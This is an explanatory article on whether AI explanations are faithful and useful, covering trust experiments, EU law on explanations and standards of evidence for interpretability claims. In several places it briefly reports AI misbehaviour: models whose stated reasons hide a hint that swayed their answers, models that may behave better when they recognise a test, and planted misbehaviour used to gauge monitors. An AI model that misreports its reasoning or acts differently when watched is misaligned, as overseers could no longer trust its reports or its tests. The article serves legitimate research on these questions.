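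Researchers can plant misbehaviour in a model, as AuditBench does, and count how often a monitor catches it and how often the monitor flags harmless transcripts. They cannot count errors this way for an NLA's statement about why Mythos 5 kept going.

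## Explanations given to users: trust experiments and European law

A loan officer usually can't rerun the model to test an explanation, as an auditor can. He sees a recommendation and a reason, and must decide whether to follow the recommendation. The explanation helps him if it leads him to follow the model more often when it is right and overrule it more often when it is wrong. Several groups have tested in experiments whether explanations have this effect. European law now gives people affected by some automated decisions a right to an explanation.

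### The reliance gap

In such an experiment, researchers give people advice, some of it wrong, and record how often they follow it. The reliance gap is the share of correct advice that people follow minus the share of wrong advice that they follow:

reliance gap = P(follow | correct advice) − P(follow | wrong advice)

The gap is how much more often a person follows the model when it is right than when it is wrong. It is 100 points for someone who always knows when to follow the model, and zero for someone who follows everything or decides by tossing a coin. A large gap is a sign of warranted trust, because people rely on the model less where it is less reliable.

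Suppose the loan officer follows 70 percent of the model's correct recommendations and 40 percent of its wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. The bank then adds explanations, and he follows 90 percent of the correct recommendations and 80 percent of the wrong ones, so the gap falls to 10 points. He trusts the model more but is worse at telling its correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

His decisions may still improve. If he can only approve or refuse, he is right whenever he follows correct advice or overrules wrong advice. With a model that is right 80 percent of the time, the explanations raise his accuracy from 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 68 percent to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76 percent. With a model that is right half the time, they lower it from 65 to 55 percent. So when a model is good enough, anything that makes people agree with it more will improve their accuracy, even a false explanation.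 But with the better model, the bank would get 80 percent accuracy by always following the model's advice, without the officer.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study, people recognised fake hotel reviews with 51.1 percent accuracy on their own and 74.6 percent with an AI that explained its advice, but the AI alone scored 87.0 percent.

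They therefore set up tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions right. Some workers had no help, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that LIME had picked as important. About 100 people completed each version.

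On the beer reviews, people were 82 percent accurate alone, 89 percent with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

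On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less. If so, people are best able to resist a convincing explanation when they could have done the task themselves.

The team tried to reduce blind agreement by also showing the best evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the AI when it was unsure, as intended. But doubting the AI doesn't help someone who can't find the right answer alone, and people's final decisions were not significantly more accurate.

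In another version, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, so any match with what the model had relied on was luck. Yet on the beer reviews, 70 percent of the people who saw these phrases called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. The ratings therefore tracked how plausible the explanations were, as Jacovi and Goldberg would have predicted.

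### A model with nothing hidden

The explanations in these tests may have been poor. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by showing people the model itself, as Rudin recommends. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a weight and added the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two or eight features, but its predictions were nearly always the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

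People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature version's predictions followed those. Following the formula more closely would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overestimated the apartment's price. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, although the bathroom weight that caused it was on their screens. The result was the same with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

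Too much information seems to have been the reason. In a later experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula, and those with a visible formula then corrected its mistakes better than before. In another, a note pointed out the apartments with unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The problem was therefore inattention, which better design can reduce. But someone can only write such a note if they already know which cases are unusual. The evidence is also narrow. It depends mostly on one invented apartment, and it comes from laypeople, whereas an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms at once.

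This weakens one argument for interpretable models but does not refute it. The loan officer can read every line of a scorecard that takes 80 points off for Ana's postcode, but he still has to notice that deduction and ask whether it is fair.

### Leaving out race and gender

People also use explanations to decide whether to adopt a model. In *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), law students with some knowledge of American bail decisions judged a model that predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. In an earlier survey, the students had said they wanted such a model to consider past jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that did the opposite.

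Each of 41 students saw either this model or one of three simpler sets of rules that imitated it. Each set gave the same answer as the model for at least 97 percent of defendants in the test data, a measure called fidelity.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model enough to deploy it (%) |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1 |
| Rules with race and gender, and with jail terms and missed court dates | 10 |
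| Rules without any of these four | 70 |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates, without race and gender | 88 |

The groups were small (9.1 percent is one person in eleven), but the difference is too large to attribute to their size. All the students had read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes.

The misleading rules could imitate the model so well because other information about a defendant, such as a postcode (Lakkaraju and Bastani's example), partly gives away race and gender. In Ana's bank, the postcode would be the information left out, and the explanation would use her type of housing and the distance to her nearest branch instead. A fidelity score cannot reveal such omissions because it only compares answers on existing cases. An intervention can, because changing only a defendant's race will sometimes change the model's answer but never the answer of rules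 that don't mention race.

Letting people ask their own questions may also help, though this was tried with only six other students, too few to settle the matter. They could explore the model with a program that answered questions such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

### Doctors and language models

Studies in medicine have mostly measured accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the heatmap. The second increase, equivalent to a fifth of a scan per surgeon, was not statistically significant.

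The same review reports that 118 participants preferred explanations showing how an image would have to differ for the AI to change its answer. They rated these explanations higher than heatmaps for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and the beer review results are a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of better decisions.

Some studies do report a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one, but the advice in that study was always correct, so anyone who agreed with it more often was bound to become more accurate. The result covers only the first half of the reliance gap, and by the same measure the loan officer's rise from 70 to 90 percent would also count as an improvement.

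Language models can give doctors a full argument for a diagnosis, which makes it more important to separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, researchers randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups for a radiology task. One group had no help, and the others received a language model's advice as a plain answer, as a comparison of possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. The plain-answer group makes this a good design, because any improvement in the explanation groups over the physicians without help could come entirely from the advice.

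Measuring the reliance gap also requires counting cases with wrong advice separately. Step-by-step reasoning could widen the gap and still be unfaithful, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 when adding.

### Trust that rests on testing

If explanations add so little, people may not need them. The philosophers London (2019) and Krishnan (2020) argue that trust in a system can rest on its tested performance, even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues also count trust based on testing as warranted.

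The experiment with the reviews gives this argument some support. Bansal and colleagues had used held-out examples to adjust the AI's confidence score to match how often the AI was right. The score therefore came from testing and contained no reasons, and adding explanations to it brought no measurable benefit.

The usual reply is that a test is informative only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. Conditions may change, as in Lipton's pneumonia example. Unlike aspirin in a clinical trial, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. There is some evidence of such recognition in Claude models.

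The strength of this reply depends on the system. The bank's model cannot distinguish real applications from invented ones, so the bank can submit a thousand invented applications that differ only in postcode and trust the result. Test results are weaker evidence about a language model that acts on its own for hours. That is a reason to want something besides tests, but an explanation that nobody has checked is still not a good substitute.

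Testing is also not enough for Ana, who wants to contest a single decision. She can't learn what to contest from a report that the model is right about 90 percent of applicants.

### The customer who was refused a phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a real case much like hers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator based its refusal on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

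The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. CK complained, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide this information. The company had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. It challenged the order in court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court decided that the information was insufficient, but the company gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision.

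There were also clear signs that the information was false. The score the company sent CK showed very good credit, but its actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

A second Austrian court then had to decide what the company must disclose to her, and appointed an expert. He wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether the law required this much disclosure.

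The judges held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated procedure worked and how it led to the result. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement, because most people could not use either to contest a decision. But the company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for giving no explanation. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it fails because it doesn't account for the result of the actual profiling, which the Court required the company to explain.

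Trade secrets don't remove the duty either. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### The duty to be accurate and the means of checking

The word "actually" makes this a duty to give a faithful explanation. The sentence about Ana's debts would breach that duty, however sensible it sounds, because the model rejected her for her postcode.

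In an opinion issued before the judgment, the Court of Justice's Advocate General, Richard de la Tour, said the information should be complete enough for the person to verify it, including whether there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The final judgment does not repeat this condition. The Austrian court had asked directly whether people must be able to check the explanation, and the judges answered by describing what a company has to explain.

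CK's case was unusually easy because the company sent her a good score after its profiling had led to her being refused a contract, so anyone could see that something was wrong. Ana's explanation contains no such clue because it fits her rejection perfectly.

The judges came closest to setting a test when they suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is an intervention on the model's input, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same instead of importance scores. Such an explanation would reveal the postcode rule if the bank had to vary the postcode. But the bank chooses which changes to report, so it could truthfully say that Ana would still have been rejected with somewhat lower debts, without mentioning the postcode.

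### The AI Act's two duties

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The person whom the automated decision concerns | The procedure and principles actually applied |
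| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer of the system | The organisation that uses it | How to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses it | The person affected | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 concerns the loan officer. If the bank buys its model, the article obliges the seller to supply instructions that cover, among other things, the model's accuracy and, where applicable, any information it can provide to explain its output. Ana has no claim under Article 13, but Article 86 concerns her.

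Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation. The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank might argue that it doesn't apply because an officer makes the final decision. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and its phrase "the main elements of the decision" is looser than the one in the Court's ruling.

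A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed part of this. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk requirements as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (previously August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (previously August 2027). Article 13 is one of these requirements, so it will apply to a credit model from December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, in a section on remedies, so its date may not have moved with the others. CK's right under the GDPR already applies.

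None of the three rules requires anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful. The GDPR right comes closest because the explanation must be true, but courts and authorities check this only after someone complains. Article 13 is meant to ensure that users can interpret a system's output, but the apartment experiments show that people can understand a model well and still miss its mistakes.

Technical standards could fill the gap, since developers are supposed to use them to meet the high-risk requirements. A standard might require developers to change the factors an explanation includes and those it omits, and compare the effects on the output. However, the standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU cite this delay as one reason for amending the Act in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

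## What evidence each kind of claim requires

A technical standard for explanations would have to prescribe a test, and the right test depends on what the explanation claims. Suppose an engineer at Ana's bank says that the model "looks at" Ana's postcode. The engineer may mean only that the model's activations contain the postcode, or that the model uses it in its decision. She may mean a particular mechanism, for example that the model first uses the postcode to estimate how risky the neighbourhood is. She may mean that nothing else affected the decision. Or she may expect the same to hold for next month's applicants and the next version of the model.

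The table ranks these claims from weakest to strongest, but the ranking is imperfect because a claim about new inputs can accompany any of the others. For example, a probe that only detects information can work on one set of applications and fail on the next.

| Claim | Minimum test | What would count against it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A simple probe reads it on held-out inputs, and does much worse with shuffled labels. To credit the model's training, the probe must also beat one on a network with random weights | The baselines do about as well | Met: the board inside Othello-GPT. Failed: the non-linear probe on ELMo, which learned nonsense labels almost as well as grammar |
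| The model uses it | Remove or change the information inside the model, and compare with an equally large change that leaves it alone | The output stays the same, or the comparison change has as much effect | Met: parts of speech in BERT. Failed: phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer |
| This is how the model uses it | Change an intermediate step and get the specific output that this account predicts and rival accounts do not | A different output, or a rival account that fits equally well | Met for one step: swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Failed: small XOR networks, where thousands of accounts fitted |
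| Nothing important is left out | Search for the omission that does most damage, or plant flaws and count how many the method misses | One omitted part that changes the output, or one missed flaw | Failed: the 26 heads in GPT-2 small, and concept scores that leaked other information |
| The finding holds for new inputs and other models | Fix the explanation, then test it on kinds of input and on models that played no part in finding it | Its predictions become much worse | Met in part: the Texas step, which also appeared in Gemma-2-2B. Failed: deception probes on the bracket test |

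The best results in the nine cases concern use, or a single step of a mechanism. Heatmaps are supposed to show what a model used, but some looked the same after researchers had randomised the network. Sparse autoencoders have helped people find things to test, which is weaker than showing that the features they produce are the model's own. A single sentence from an NLA can contain claims of different strength. In the remark about a user's first language, only the mention of Russian was well supported.

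Testing cannot prove that an explanation leaves nothing important out, because it may omit something the tester did not think of. Researchers can plant objectives in a model and measure how often a method misses them, but the results apply only to similar flaws. An explanation could also pass every test in the table without helping a loan officer, so researchers need to measure his reliance gap separately.

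### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a three-level scale from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causation. At the first level, association, the bank asks whether certain activations tend to go with rejections. At the second, intervention, it changes those activations for a thousand applicants and measures how the approval rate changes. At the third, counterfactual, it asks whether Ana would have been approved if her activations had been different. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. For example, the intervention could raise the approval rate by five percentage points even though Ana would be rejected either way.

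If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse more often, researchers can claim that the change affects refusals under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new jailbreaks.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, which seems too pessimistic for a neural network. The bank can run Ana's application twice, changing one activation the second time, whereas a doctor cannot both treat a patient and leave her untreated. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed, a problem they also raise. If the model also uses her postcode to estimate her commuting costs, the bank has to decide whether that estimate should change too, and the result may depend on its choice.

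In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and the researchers attribute the gap more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

### Stating the assumptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls for authors to state what has to be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. Under this proposal, authors would state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section and give, for each one, a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.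 They would also discuss how their conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

For the name-choosing circuit, one assumption would be that it contains all the routes by which the model does the task, and another would be that patching does not activate parallel routes. Wang and colleagues published the circuit paper a year before Makelov and colleagues' work on such routes, so Lin and Liu's complaint that they never engaged with that work is unfair. Wang and colleagues also ran a test closely related to the first assumption and reported that their circuit failed it.

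Lin and Liu first audited ten papers and found no section on such assumptions in any of them. They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found none. However, these coders read only abstracts and basic information about each paper, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The finding therefore rests mostly on the first ten papers, which Lin and Liu picked deliberately and only one person coded.

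The abstracts are better evidence of a different habit, which is using a good score to support a causal claim without explaining how the score supports it. The coders found this in 19 of the 30 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one. Under the strict rule, it occurred in all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patching results have made researchers in that area more careful, though the numbers are small.

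### Would a second analyst agree?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, each for a different use. To repair a fault, engineers need a claim about its cause that a test could refute. To detect bad reasoning behind a good answer, they need a finding that recurs when the conditions change. To anticipate failures, they need predictions about inputs nobody has tried.

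A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that one neuron makes it choose the masculine form, and that in the data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The labels "doctor" and "man" then describe the neuron equally well. If "doctor" is right, the model infers gender from a profession, which may be a bias. If "man" is right, the neuron only passes on a gender the model already has. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor would distinguish the two labels.

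Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured reproducibility for the circuit that chooses between Mary and John. Mahale combined published choices of discovery method, ablation, scoring metric and other settings into 15,840 analyses, having fixed the plan in advance. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. If n_c analyses lead to statement c, and N is the total number, the chance that two different analyses disagree is

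F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

If six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late ones, F, the share of pairs of analyses that disagree, is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53 percent. In Mahale's experiment it was 73.2 percent. The most common statement, reached by 41.1 percent of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next, reached by 28.5 percent, was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale would accept a statement for filing only if a large majority of the analyses led to it, at least 80 percent under the most lenient planned limit.

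Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and looked only at which layers they pointed to, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed, against 38 percent for random circuits. The analyses therefore did better than chance, but were not reliable enough to file. The study covers one small model and one task. It also gives every published setting equal weight, but Miller and colleagues showed that different ablations test different things, so some of the statements may answer different questions.

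Reproducibility is necessary for this kind of claim but far from sufficient. A regulator could make analysts agree by prescribing every setting, but they would agree even if the prescribed procedure were faulty.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with standard methods. They found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content of the pictures. They had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some showed a response by chance.

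*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. Heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit methods have all produced convincing results on networks with random weights. A finding should therefore come with a null hypothesis, which precisely describes a situation where there is nothing to find, and an error rate, which is the chance of getting a result that good in that situation.

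For random networks, the calculation is simple. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights. Then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

Suppose the bank's probe for age is right 78 percent of the time on a test set where guessing would give 50. The bank then trains the same kind of probe on 100 random copies of the model, and six of them reach 78 percent or more. So p = 7/101, about 0.07. This is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the bank cannot claim that its model learned to represent age. If none of the copies had scored that high, p would have been 1/101, about 0.01.

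Now suppose the bank looks for ten properties at each of 12 layers, which makes 120 tests. If the model had learned nothing about any of them, about six tests would still pass the 0.05 limit by chance. A standard correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0004. With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01, so the bank would need at least 2,399 copies to meet the corrected limit. Méloux and colleagues are right that 20 copies are enough for the 0.05 limit, but only for a single test.

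In one experiment, probes on BERT predicted whether a film review was positive. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their scores distinguishable from those of probes on 100 random networks. For parts of speech, the scores were distinguishable only at the middle layers. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Comparison with random networks is therefore useful for measuring what training added, but it is a poor test of whether information is present at all.

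Baselines do not help when several explanations fit the same trained network. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model. A similar model at Ana's bank could have two units, A and B, that each switch on if an applicant's postcode is on a list, and reject her if either is on. An explanation that contains only A reproduces every decision, and so does one that contains only B. Both are equally simple, so the bank cannot choose between them on that basis. But if the bank forces A on for an applicant from another postcode, the model rejects her, while the explanation with only B predicts approval. Forcing B on refutes the explanation with only A in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both units. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

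### Scrambling one variable

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a narrower baseline for each claim, one that removes the variable in question and keeps everything else as similar as possible. The experiments concerned the reasons language models give after answering. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations mentioned the expert in at most 6.4 percent of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the hint internally while writing their explanations.

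One test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which shifted the model's prediction for the explanation by 0.194. Copying activations from a run with a different hint shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect was unrelated to which option the hint named.

Another test looked for a direction that encodes the hint. In Llama-3.2-3B, one direction predicted differences between hints almost perfectly (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Removing it had a tiny effect on the explanation, about 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the hint itself, but clearly more than removing random directions with similar statistics. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a direction by the same procedure with scrambled hint labels, and removing it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. A rule fixed before the final test required the scrambled version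 to stay clearly below 50 percent, so the result failed, though it would have looked like a positive finding if random directions had been the only comparison.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed in one version of the experiment. A separate check showed that the intervention had changed the model's activations about three to twelve times as much as the control interventions had, which could explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this problem, and did not change the rule.

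Fixing thresholds in advance stops researchers from moving them later, but the thresholds can still be poorly chosen. One preset rule required the control's effect to lie between −0.10 and 0.10. The largest effect of any hint direction was 0.0028, so the rule was unlikely to reject anything.

Under this standard, a failed test means only that the claim is not established, because the model might use the hint in a way nobody tested. This applies to most failures in the table above, including the one for phrase boundaries in BERT.

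### Matching the steps as well as the output

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the most demanding standard, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the model's own over a stated range of inputs. The paper contrasts this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs match. Wang and colleagues measured behavioural faithfulness when they reported 87 percent for their circuit. The transcoder that replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table was behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

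This definition of what a claim about mechanism should mean is hard to apply. An explanation consists of words or pseudocode and a model's activations are lists of numbers, so someone has to translate between them. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that their programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise.

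### How strict the standards should be

Strict tests can hinder early research. Lan and colleagues want guidelines for auditing interpretability papers, but they think it was good for the field to start out free-form. They would keep the guidelines minimal and open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work altogether, since its purpose is to produce hypotheses. This exemption depends on readers remembering that the work was exploratory, and they have not always done so with NLA explanations.

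Partial explanations have also been useful. The name-choosing circuit and the NLA's remarks about Russian both led to findings that held up, so a rule that suppressed such results would have done harm. But the proposals mainly limit what researchers may conclude from such results, and both findings would still stand under those limits.

Another argument for leniency is that people should judge explanations by how useful they are. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) holds that in high-stakes decisions, explanations have to fit the concepts their users already have, and suggests measuring how well the explanations match experts' reasoning. That makes sense for an explanation a doctor has to act on, but as a test of truth it would favour the false explanation about Ana's debts.

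Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists at DeepMind that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed on that task but fail in the real situation. The evidence they require depends on the purpose. Finding a group of directions that together represent a concept may be enough to steer a model, but editing a single fact requires isolating the individual direction.

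The proposals disagree most about whether there is one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation. Méloux and colleagues think the right explanation depends on the question, although a precise question has an objectively best answer. They want researchers to report every explanation that fits equally well. In practice the two views require much the same evidence, because anyone looking for the one true algorithm also needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

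*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats interpretability as a formal property that researchers can check by proof or measurement. It requires user studies only for claims that people can predict a model's behaviour or intervene on it correctly. This separation is useful as long as nobody takes a formal result as evidence that people will benefit.

Lin and Liu ask for disclosure, while Eftekharizadeh and Mahale set numerical limits that a result can fail. Disclosure is easier to adopt, but a paper could comply without running any new tests, by stating what finding would count against each assumption. That is probably enough for a hypothesis that someone will go on to test, but it is too little for a claim that a bank files with a regulator or a company uses to justify releasing a model.
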